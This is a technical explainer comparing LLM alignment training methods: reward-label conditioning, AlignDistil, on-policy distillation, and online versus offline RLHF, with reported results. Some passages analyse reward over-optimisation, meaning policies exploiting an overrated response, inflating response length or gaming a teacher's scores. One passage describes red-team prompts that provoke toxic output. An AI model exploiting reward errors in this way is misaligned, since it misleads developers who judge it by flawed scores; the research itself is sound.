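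The experiments in "Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" used models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with reward labels. Discarding low-scoring documents before training also worked well, but on two of the three goals it reduced general ability more than any other method. Labels avoid much of this loss because the model still learns from the low-scoring text. Reward-weighted regression did poorly both at meeting the goals and at preserving general ability.

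Early labels worked better than late ones. On personal information, the labelled model scored 0.0013 (lower is better). The best models that received feedback only in the second half of training scored 0.0018, and the best that received it only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. But these were small models, and a simple program could check each goal. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their tests. Their results therefore don't show how labels compare with well-tuned RLHF on a goal like helpfulness.

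Two other methods apply labels during fine-tuning. Quark, from 2022, labels the model's own samples by reward band, trains the model to predict each sample from its band's label, and samples again using the top label. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. SteerLM, from Nvidia researchers in 2023, uses several labels at once, such as quality, humour and toxicity. A model trained on human ratings labels the data, and users set the values they want in the prompt.

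### Labels above anything in the data

Conditioning on a label is another use of Bayes' rule. If a fraction q of the reference model's responses get the good label, a perfectly trained model given that label makes each of those responses 1/q times as likely and never writes the others. In the running example, a threshold of 2 gives the good label to B and C, which together make up 10% of responses. Given that label, the model writes B 99.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time.

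Labels can even reproduce the target of RLHF. Suppose the developer marks each response as good at random, with probability

exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest possible reward. Conditioning on the good marker then gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution. At β = 0.25, C always gets the marker, while B gets it about six times in a million. C therefore makes up 99.3% of the marked responses, as in the RLHF optimum. But the developer needs about 10,000 samples to obtain one marked response, so the sampling problem hasn't gone away.

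Now suppose the dataset contains only As and Bs, labelled with their scores of 1 and 2, and a user requests a 5. No training text had that label, so the training loss doesn't depend on what the model writes after it, and nothing in training particularly favors C. The model might treat 5 like 2 and write B, or it might exaggerate whatever distinguished B from A, such as length, well past the point where this helps.

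Quark avoids unseen labels because its top band always contains examples, but it can improve only by sampling better ones. With SteerLM, a user can request an unseen combination, such as the highest humour and the highest quality together, even if each label is common on its own.

Conditioning on high rewards can also favor lucky actions over good ones. Suppose a safe action always earns 1/2, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise. Every example with a reward of 1 is a gamble, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. This problem arises when an agent's actions have uncertain results or when human raters label inconsistently. It doesn't arise when a fixed reward model scores a finished response, because the same text always gets the same score.

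### Whether conditioning is safer than RLHF

Some alignment researchers have argued that conditioning is safer than RLHF because a model conditioned on a score that good human writing regularly reaches is less likely to produce strange text that exploits scoring errors. They also expect conditioning to preserve more variety, because the model is trained to produce typical responses with that label instead of the highest-scoring one.

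The argument about scoring errors can be tested on response D, which is as rare as C and worthless but gets a score of 6:

| Target | KL divergence from the reference model | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum at β = 0.58 | 2.3 | 26% | 1.19 |
| Condition on a score of at least 2 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| Condition on a score of at least 5 | 8.5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Condition on a score of 6 | 9.2 | 100% | 0 |

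At the same KL divergence, a modest label does much better than RLHF here. The label records only that D passed the threshold, so D's inflated score gives it no advantage over B. Best-of-N offers similar protection because it uses only rankings. The label's drawback is that it gives C no advantage over B either, and its protection disappears when the user requests the highest score. The protection also works only against rare errors. If a third of the responses above the threshold are flattering falsehoods, a third of the conditioned model's responses will be too.

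The evidence on variety is thinner. Korbak and colleagues found that labelled training produced somewhat less varied text than ordinary pretraining, but no collapse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned to imitate highly rated samples and did collapse, though it may have copied this from RLHF models.

Models trained with labels can also still be provoked into writing bad text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to do this, over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the labelled models scored up to ten times better than ordinary models, but the attacks were still becoming more effective in the final rounds. A labelled model has learned to write bad text after the bad marker, so developers have to stop users from inserting that marker.

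Another claim is that reinforcement learning turns a text predictor into an agent with goals, while conditioning leaves it a predictor. This is hard to test because both methods produce a model that outputs next-token probabilities. The safety advantage in the example comes from choosing a modest target, which a developer can also do in RLHF by raising β.

### The reward implied by a pair of models

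Any fine-tuned model π_tuned, compared with its starting point, implies a reward, as in the derivation of DPO. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so this reward is a sum over tokens, up to a constant for each prompt:

r(x, y) = sum over t of β · log( π_tuned(y_t | x, text so far) / π_ref(y_t | x, text so far) )

If fine-tuning raised the probability of "however" at some position from 2% to 8%, that token contributes β · log 4 to the reward, or 0.14 at β = 0.1. Comparing two language models in this way gives a score at every token, whereas an ordinary reward model gives one score at the end of a response. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) interprets the token score as an advantage, meaning how much better the token is than an average choice at that point, and uses it to train small models.

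The interpretation is exact only if fine-tuning reached its optimum. Suppose a run at β = 0.25 never sampled C, and the tuned model writes A 14% of the time and B 86% of the time, with C as rare as before. The log ratios imply that C is 0.54 points worse than B, when it is actually 3 points better. A student trained on this implied reward learns the same error.

### AlignDistil

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, put the implied reward of a DPO model back into the RLHF objective. Let β₀ be the penalty weight used to train the DPO model and β the weight in the new objective. Both the reward and the penalty are now sums over tokens, so they can be combined at each position into a single target:

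loss = average over y ∼ π of β · sum over t of KL( π(· | x, text so far) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, text so far) )

teacher logits = (β₀/β) · DPO logits + (1 − β₀/β) · reference logits

Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. The dots mean the divergence covers the whole vocabulary. When β₀/β = 1, the teacher is the DPO model. A ratio of 2 amplifies DPO's changes. For example, if the reference model splits evenly between two tokens and the DPO model splits 70% to 30%, the teacher splits 84% to 16%.

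Zhang and colleagues present this loss as equivalent to RLHF with the implied reward. The equivalence is exact when β₀ = β. For other ratios, their proof drops a normalising term as if it were constant, but the term depends on the text so far, which the policy generates. For example, suppose the reference and DPO models both give equal probability to two opening words, A and B. After A, the reference model gives two continuations 50% each, while the DPO model gives them 90% and 10%. After B, both models split evenly between two continuations. With β₀/β = 2, the RLHF optimum starts with A 62% of the time, because A leads to a better continuation. The token-level teacher starts with A 50% of the time, because each token's target doesn't account for what the token makes possible later.

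The practical method changes the teacher further. It adds a "reverse" DPO model, trained with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, and moves the teacher away from it. The move is larger at tokens where the two DPO models disagree more. The experiments used two models with 1.5 billion parameters and about 63,000 prompts, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, Qwen2.5 | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5 |
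|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.1% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| PPO with a reward model | 4.9% | 18.1% | 15.9% |
| AlignDistil on the policy's own samples | 12.9% | 19.5% | 24.0% |
| AlignDistil on fixed responses | 11.8% | 21.2% | 24.1% |

AlignDistil did about as well on fixed responses as on fresh samples, so the gain came mostly from the teacher's targets, not from what the policy found by sampling. Some of the gain also came from optimising harder: DPO with one-tenth the penalty weight reached 10.7% on Qwen2, though the smaller weight didn't help on Qwen2.5.

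Over-optimisation is still possible. On Qwen2.5, replacing the adaptive extrapolation weight with a constant weight of 2 raised the length-adjusted win rate to 25.2%, but the average response was nearly twice as long as with a weight of 1.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote. Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, describe the standard procedure:

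1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of that response.
3. Each token gets the reward log π_teacher(y_t | x, text so far) − log π(y_t | x, text so far).
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 30% and the teacher gave it 3%, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher 60%, the reward is 1.8. Averaged over the student's responses, the total reward is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), so maximising it minimises the reverse KL divergence. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most implementations credit each token only with its own reward and ignore its effect on later tokens.

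The teacher gives feedback on every token the student samples, whether the response succeeds or fails, so the student doesn't have to search for a reward. Heo and colleagues threw away the correct answers in their training data and sampled only one response per question. GRPO would learn nothing from a single response, because it compares each response with others to the same prompt.

In the earlier example, the answer needs five tokens with a 1% chance each, and reinforcement learning has to sample all five together. If a teacher gives each of these tokens a probability of 90%, the student still samples the first one only about once in a hundred attempts, but that token earns a reward of log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, even if the rest of the response is wrong. As the first token becomes common, the student more often reaches the point where the second is needed, and so on, so it does five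 short searches instead of one very long one.

A loss over the whole vocabulary, like AlignDistil's, can change a token's probability without the student sampling that token. But with the reverse KL, the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to the student's probability for that token, so it starts small for rare tokens. As *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) explains, on-policy distillation adjusts the relative probabilities of tokens within the student's current distribution. If the student never writes the start of a solution, it gets no feedback on the rest.

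Bao and colleagues tested how well this transfers the results of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as teachers, using GRPO on 14,800 mathematics problems, and then distilled them into models without this training. When student and teacher were the same size, the student's best accuracy was within 0.5 points of that from direct reinforcement learning at all five sizes.

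A small teacher could also improve a larger student. In every such pair, the student's best accuracy exceeded the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. A larger teacher wasn't always better for small students, since the smallest student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one.

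Some students' accuracy later fell while their reward from the teacher kept rising. This is over-optimisation again, with the teacher's probabilities as the flawed reward. Removing the reward model removes its errors, but the student can still over-optimise a substitute for correctness.

### Learning from what changed in the teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation can reward mistakes. If the student gives a wrong token a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 1%, the token earns a positive reward even though both probabilities are low. Heo and colleagues found such cases by scoring deliberately wrong solutions. A student would seldom sample a token with such a low probability, so the examples may overstate how often this happens in training.

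Their method, on-policy delta distillation, replaces the reward with

log π_teacher(y_t | x, text so far) − log π_base(y_t | x, text so far)

where π_base is the teacher before its post-training. This is the implied reward of the teacher's own fine-tuning. The method subtracts the average reward at each position and updates a token only when the ordinary distillation signal has the same sign. Without that condition, the student would keep moving after it had matched the teacher.

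The researchers trained Qwen3 students for 100 steps on mathematics, science and coding questions. These are average accuracies on seven mathematics tests, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers:

| Student | Before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Delta distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, no thinking | 34.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
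| 8 billion parameters, no thinking | 46.9% | 65.9% | 71.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, thinking | 59.2% | 57.1% | 62.7% |
| 8 billion parameters, thinking | 73.7% | 72.2% | 75.9% |

Both methods produced large gains when the students answered without thinking. With thinking, the students were already strong, and ordinary distillation made them worse. Delta distillation can also make a student worse. A Gemma 4 student scored 55.2% on coding tests before distillation, 49.5% after delta distillation and 36.9% after ordinary distillation.

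Part of the trouble may be that much of the training signal in ordinary distillation concerns style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between teacher and student on mathematical reasoning was 3.5 times as large at tokens related to style as at mathematical ones. Their method scales updates by how far the student has moved from its pretrained base, and keeps only the updates that agree in direction with the teacher. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics tasks by 7.8 to 10.4 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

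### Distilling an over-trained copy of the student

The teacher can be an over-trained copy of the student, as in Chen, Wang and Yan's *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026). In each round, they sample sixteen responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, check the answers, and train the copy on this fixed batch for dozens of steps with little restraint. This uses the data thoroughly but moves the copy further than its improvement requires. They then train the student, starting from its state before the round, on the same batch. Each token's reward is the log ratio of its probability under the copy to its probability under the old student. A limit on the size of the updates keeps the student close to where it started.

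They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Average accuracy | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.9% | 0 |
| Teacher, first round | 73.8% | 0.041 |
| Student, first round | 71.1% | 0.010 |
| Student, third round | 76.4% | 0.037 |
| Two rounds without distillation | 74.0% | 0.054 |

After three rounds, the student was more accurate than the first teacher and had moved slightly less. One of the three competitions was also used in choosing the training settings, which may have inflated the averages. But accuracy also rose on the other two, from 81.1% to 84.5% and from 66.6% to 73.5%.

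A teacher that performs poorly could also help. One copy trained with a cruder loss averaged 36.4% across five tests, compared with 68.5% for the starting model. Chen and colleagues took the log ratio between this copy and an earlier checkpoint from the same run, and a student trained on that signal reached 71.1%. The ratio captures what changed as the copy recovered, which can be useful even if the copy is still poor. They don't have a theoretical explanation of when this works.

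This method uses no stronger model, so everything the student learns about correctness comes from checking its own samples. Distillation makes better use of those samples, but the exploration that produced them is still passive.

### Keeping the outcome reward

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines a teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning. The correctness of the whole response still determines whether an update makes it more or less likely. For better-than-average responses, the teacher redistributes the update among the tokens, giving more weight to those where its probability is higher than the student's. Other responses get the ordinary update, so a teacher's unusual preferences can't turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one.

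The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with GRPO. Across ten mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 59.0% with this method, 57.4% with reinforcement learning alone and 56.0% with on-policy distillation alone. Two smaller students also did best with the combined method. But because the method still uses the outcome reward, it still has the sampling problem. If every response in a group is wrong, the group provides no update for the teacher to redistribute.

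### Producing the teacher

These methods move the search for good responses into the teacher's training. AlignDistil trains its teachers with DPO on an existing preference dataset, so they need no reinforcement learning. The scaling study and Distilled Reinforcement Learning use teachers trained with GRPO, and Extreme Region Policy Distillation trains its own teachers on checked answers. If a teacher's training never included responses like C, distillation can't reliably pass on their value.

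A developer can save by running reinforcement learning once on a small model and distilling the result into several larger ones. Bao and colleagues also tried distilling in a chain, with each student teaching the next larger model. The later teachers were more accurate than the original small model, but the final students did worse than those taught directly by the small model.

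## How non-exploring training compares with online reinforcement learning

Online RLHF scores the policy's latest responses, which an offline method doesn't use. But the scores come from a reward model that is usually trained on the same human comparisons as the offline method, so it isn't obvious that scoring new responses should help.

### The same loss with different responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) compared online and offline training by changing only where the training responses came from. Both versions used the IPO loss, which gives every pair of responses the same target gap. The offline version drew its pairs from a fixed dataset. The online version drew them from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset picked the winner of each pair. An 11-billion-parameter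 "golden" model replaced human raters, both to label the dataset and to judge the finished policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve and to over-optimise. On all four tasks (summarising, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat), the online version generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. They tried several settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, although earlier work had tuned that setting for summarising.

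They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on chat |
| The fixed responses are poor | Use responses from a fully trained online policy instead | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
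| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare this accuracy with the quality of their writing | Almost no relation |
| The loss is at fault | Imitate the better response in each pair and ignore the other | The gap remained, except on chat |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so shuffling changes only when the policy trains on each pair. A little shuffling did no harm, but a full shuffle removed most of the online run's advantage. The policy apparently learns most from responses similar to those it currently generates.

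This also explains why better data didn't help. In the running example, a pair of B and C can teach the policy to prefer C to B, but it doesn't directly train the policy to stop writing A, which makes up 90% of its responses. In another test, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

The coverage explanation has more support than the table shows. When the policy just imitated the better response, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of three tasks. But a developer can't use this data to avoid online training, since collecting it requires an online run.

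### Tasks on which fresh responses matter

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two best-known methods directly. It also tests an iterated version of DPO, which samples new responses between rounds and labels them with a reward model or, for code, with test cases.

| Measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, 7-billion-parameter model | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
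| Helpfulness score, same model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory coding problems solved in five attempts, 34 billion parameters | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest problems solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, 34 billion parameters | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, with the rest tied. But iterated DPO was marginally safer than PPO, and a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with PPO solved fewer introductory problems than the supervised model (29.4% against 30.0%).

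These results are weaker evidence about the effect of fresh responses than Tang and colleagues' results, because PPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as their data. DPO's score of zero looks like a training collapse, since the model wrote many meaningless code fragments. The coding runs used test cases as PPO's reward, so they don't show how well PPO works with an imperfect reward model.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh responses help. They built artificial tasks with a known reward and varied how many responses the policy wrote before it was trained on them, with smaller batches giving fresher responses. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher batches improved the policy faster. When the reward favoured responses of average length,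 freshness made little difference and sometimes made training less stable.

In the short-response task, a policy that can't yet write a ten-word answer can write one slightly shorter than usual, earn a little more reward, and continue from there. Fresh sampling lets it shorten its answers one step at a time. If nothing between B and C earns extra reward, the policy can't reach response C this way, because fresh samples from it will keep missing C.

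### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by asking which responses the dataset needs to cover. Assume that the reference model wrote the dataset. Global coverage requires a single constant C_glo such that, for every possible policy π and every response,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

Local coverage asks for the same inequality, with a constant C_K, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's responses. For DPO these are the implied rewards. The shortfall in penalised value is then at most on the order of

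offline DPO: C_glo · √ε

online RLHF: C_K · √ε, with K = 2R/β

where the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. Since C_K is never larger than C_glo, the online guarantee is at least as good.

A small example shows where the difference comes from. The reference model writes y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never writes y₃. Since y₁ and y₂ are equally good, the best policy is the reference model itself. Suppose β = 0.25 and DPO's implied reward for each of them is too low by 0.1. Each probability then falls from 50% to 50% · exp(−0.1/0.25), or 33.5%, and the missing 33% goes to y₃. Comparing y₁ with y₂ can't reveal the error, because the difference between their implied rewards is still correct. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy sometimes writes y₃ and the reference model never does.

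Online RLHF can't make this mistake at its optimum, because its KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses and rises if the policy starts generating y₃. DPO's formula contains the same penalty, but training only enforces it on the responses in the dataset.

The online guarantee is less reassuring for responses that are rare rather than impossible. One example is the overrated response D, which the optimal policy at β = 0.25 writes 98% of the time. A "local" policy can also be quite far from the reference model. With scores between −1 and 1, K is 8 nats, which lets a policy always give a response that the reference model writes once in 3,000 attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_K can be exponentially large.

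Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO:

loss = DPO loss on the fixed pairs + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

HyPO generates new responses from the policy to estimate the KL term, but it needs no labels for them and no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win rate over human-written summaries from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also reduced the KL divergence by 40% and 29%, respectively. HyPO still did worse than PPO on this task, so keeping the policy close to the reference model accounts for only part of the gap.

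Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct when responses share features, as in an example from Song and colleagues. Suppose three summaries differ only in length, the reference model writes each a third of the time, and the dataset contains only the long and medium ones. People prefer the medium summary to the long one by 1 point. A policy whose log-probabilities can change only in proportion to length will then favour the short summary over the medium one by the same margin. At β = 0.25, it writes the short summary 98% of the time, and the medium one falls from 33% to 2%. Whether this policy is right depends on whether people want shorter summaries or like medium ones best.

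### A puzzle about information

The success of online RLHF seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory which says that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model contains at most the information in the comparisons and the model it started from, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any human judgements. DPO uses the same comparisons and the same starting model, so it isn't clear why training a reward model first and then a policy should do better.

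*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if the rewards implied by policies are exactly those that reward models can represent, and if training finds the exact optimum each time. Both methods then maximize likelihood, meaning that they fit the human comparisons as closely as possible.

Their experiments contradict that prediction. They trained policies on Reddit summaries with the DPO loss throughout. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model's highest and lowest choices formed a new pair. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the offline policy and started from the same supervised model. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries:

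| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not tested |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

This training is "online" in the limited sense that the policy wrote the summaries itself, all in one batch before training began. The results therefore show the value of training on the policy's own responses with a reward model's labels, but not the value of refreshing those responses during training, which Tang and colleagues tested by shuffling. The best and worst of 25 summaries also contrast more clearly than the pairs in the original human comparisons.

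### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can check whether a finished summary mentions how a story ended, while a policy has to choose every word so that there is room for the ending. DPO trains this harder skill directly from the comparisons, since it uses the policy's token probabilities as its reward.

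A reward model that is simpler than the policy should take less data to learn. As a rule of thumb, the number of comparisons needed to choose among N candidates grows with log N, so narrowing the candidates from a trillion to a thousand cuts the data needed by three quarters. Neural networks tend to find simple rules first, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Learning a simple reward model and then using reinforcement learning to find the policy that scores best under it limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO can produce any policy that fits the comparisons, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward model.

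Some of the evidence supports this directly. When choosing the best of 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than policies trained on the same comparisons. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average probability score was 0.593 for the reward model, 0.567 for a policy trained to act as one, and 0.526 for DPO. Choosing the best of 25 is a mild test, so the smaller reward model may not keep up under heavier optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models let a policy improve for longer before it over-optimised.

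They also tested other explanations. One is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier without changing its answer. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate by only about half a point. This is evidence against a need for more samples, but the original run already had about 93,000 prompts, so the benefit of adding more could already have levelled off.

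Another rival explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. One test replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models, with pairs from the supervised model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 58.8% for online DPO from the supervised model and 65.2% for online DPO from the offline policy. The paper emphasises the 65.2% result because it shows a gap even on narrower data, but that result came from a second round of training. In the fairer one-round comparison, the online advantage fell from 6.4 points on the original data to 2, which suggests that much of the original gap came from which models wrote the summaries.

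The most distinctive prediction is that the online advantage should disappear when checking an output is no easier than writing one. Two experiments tested this. With summaries limited to two words, online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other experiment, the reward was the overlap between the policy's summary and a human-written one that the reward model couldn't see. A perfect checker would need to know the human summary, and could then copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, compared with 0.354 for the offline policy.

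Both results fit the theory, but other theories predict them too. A two-word summary gives a policy little opportunity to drift from its training data, so training on fresh responses has less to correct. And a reward model without access to the reference summary may be a poor reward model, which wouldn't help whichever theory is right. Checking a response is probably easier than writing one for many tasks, but these experiments don't show how much of the online advantage comes from that difference.

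### Learning a distribution instead of maximising a reward

A competing account objects to the goal of RLHF itself. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, start from an ideal language model π* and assume that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

P(a beats b) = π*(a|x)^γ / ( π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ )

If the ideal model writes response a 80% of the time and response b 20% of the time, people choose a over b 80% of the time when γ = 1 and 67% when γ = 0.5. Training should recover this ideal distribution rather than a policy that always writes the highest-scoring response. RLHF can't do so in general, however much data it has. With a fixed β, the policy stays biased toward the reference model. As β approaches zero, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response.

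The assumption that the ideal model writes a preferred text more often than a rejected one is strong. People may prefer a particular long poem to a one-word reply without wanting a model to write that exact poem more often than the reply. In RLHF, the reference model separately supplies the base rates, meaning how likely each text is before preferences are taken into account.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), the later version of the work, derives three training methods from the assumption. Preference likelihood resembles DPO but adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. Preference distillation trains the policy to match the reward model's predicted probability (such as 73%) that one response beats another, instead of a yes-or-no label. The reverse-KL method is RLHF with an entropy bonus, which stops the policy from collapsing as β shrinks.

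With n comparisons, the guarantees on the KL divergence from the ideal model are, up to constants and the allowed chance of failure,

preference likelihood: (C_Π / γ²) · log N_Π / n

reverse KL: log N_Π / n + (C_R / γ²) · log N_R / n

N_Π and N_R count the candidate policies and reward models, and C_Π and C_R measure how well the dataset covers each set. If the set of reward models is simpler, the second bound is much smaller. Swamy and colleagues make the same assumption, so the two accounts differ on the goal of training but have largely the same explanation for why a reward model helps. This compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the likelihood method must do worse.

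In the summarising experiments, methods with a reward model were far ahead of those without one:

| Method | Reward model | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference likelihood | No | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% |
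| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Distillation did at least as well as RLHF here, with differences of about 2 points and standard deviations of roughly 1. Yun and colleagues originally said that their methods, especially preference distillation, consistently matched or beat RLHF and DPO. *Beyond RLHF* more cautiously calls them competitive. The table compares losses without isolating the effect of fresh responses, so it doesn't show that distillation would work as well on a fixed dataset. REBEL, the method closest to preference distillation, normally draws new responses every round.

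The advantage of using a reward model was much less clear in general chat, so the gap of more than 20 points on Reddit summaries is a poor guide to other tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, preference likelihood reached a length-adjusted win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, close to preference distillation's 54.5%. On Arena-Hard, the two methods without a reward model did better, scoring 45.1% and 46.5%, compared with 39.8% for REBEL and 41.9% for preference distillation.

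### Three separate advantages

People often credit "online reinforcement learning" with benefits that come from different parts of the method. A developer can have fresh samples, an explicit reward model or deliberate exploration without having all three:

| Method | Fresh samples from the current policy | Explicit reward model | Seeks novel or uncertain responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | No |
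| HyPO | Yes, unlabelled | No | No |
| Reward-model distillation on fixed pairs | No | Yes | No |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| XPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepMind's information-directed exploration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fresh samples show the policy's current mistakes. HyPO's gains of 4 to 6 points come from this alone, because nothing scores the samples. The shuffling test also isolates this effect, since both runs used the same responses and labels. But AlignDistil, which gives the policy a target for every token, worked about as well on fixed responses as on fresh ones, so fresh samples aren't always necessary. Detailed targets may reduce the need to see the policy's own mistakes.

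An explicit reward model can label any number of new responses without further human work, and it may learn people's standards from fewer comparisons than a policy would. The summarisation results in *Beyond RLHF* are the strongest evidence of this advantage, though fresh samples may account for some of the gain. SuperHF and BOND, which also train on high-scoring samples, similarly suggest that a reward model can remain useful without PPO.

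None of the comparisons between online and offline training in this section used deliberate exploration, so the fact that PPO and online DPO outperformed offline DPO isn't evidence that searching for novel or uncertain responses helps. DeepMind's reduction in human labels is better evidence, because one of DeepMind's comparisons mainly changed how the algorithm chose pairs for the rater.

For a response as rare as C, an offline dataset that already contains it could even do more good than PPO's fresh samples.

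### Computing cost and stability

DPO uses two networks, the policy and the frozen reference model, and generates no text during training. PPO usually adds a reward model and a value network, which predicts rewards, and must generate new responses throughout training. HyPO also generates text but needs neither a reward model nor a value network.

Tang and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence rather than equal compute, so their results don't show which method is better for a fixed compute budget. Swamy and colleagues came closer to an equal-compute comparison by using the same number of training steps for their online and offline runs. The online run still had to generate about 2.3 million summaries and score them with the reward model. This took little compute because the summaries were at most 53 tokens long. With long reasoning or tool use, generation would take up a much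 larger share of the compute.

Training can reuse each response. In a test by Tajwar and colleagues, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch of responses as with one, because it limits the influence of out-of-date responses. Imitating the best samples has no such limit. With this method, two updates per batch worked better than one, but many more pulled the policy back towards its older behaviour.

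PPO is also hard to tune. When Xu and colleagues trained their 34-billion-parameter coding model with batches of 64, its success rate on introductory problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The first attempt alone would have made PPO look useless for code. SuperHF's tests also found PPO hard to tune.

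DPO has fewer settings, but its failures can be harder to notice, because its loss can keep improving while the policy drifts from the reference model. Song and colleagues found that, over five passes through the summarising data, DPO drifted much further than HyPO did. To detect this, a developer has to sample from the policy and measure the divergence, which requires some of the generation that DPO was meant to avoid.
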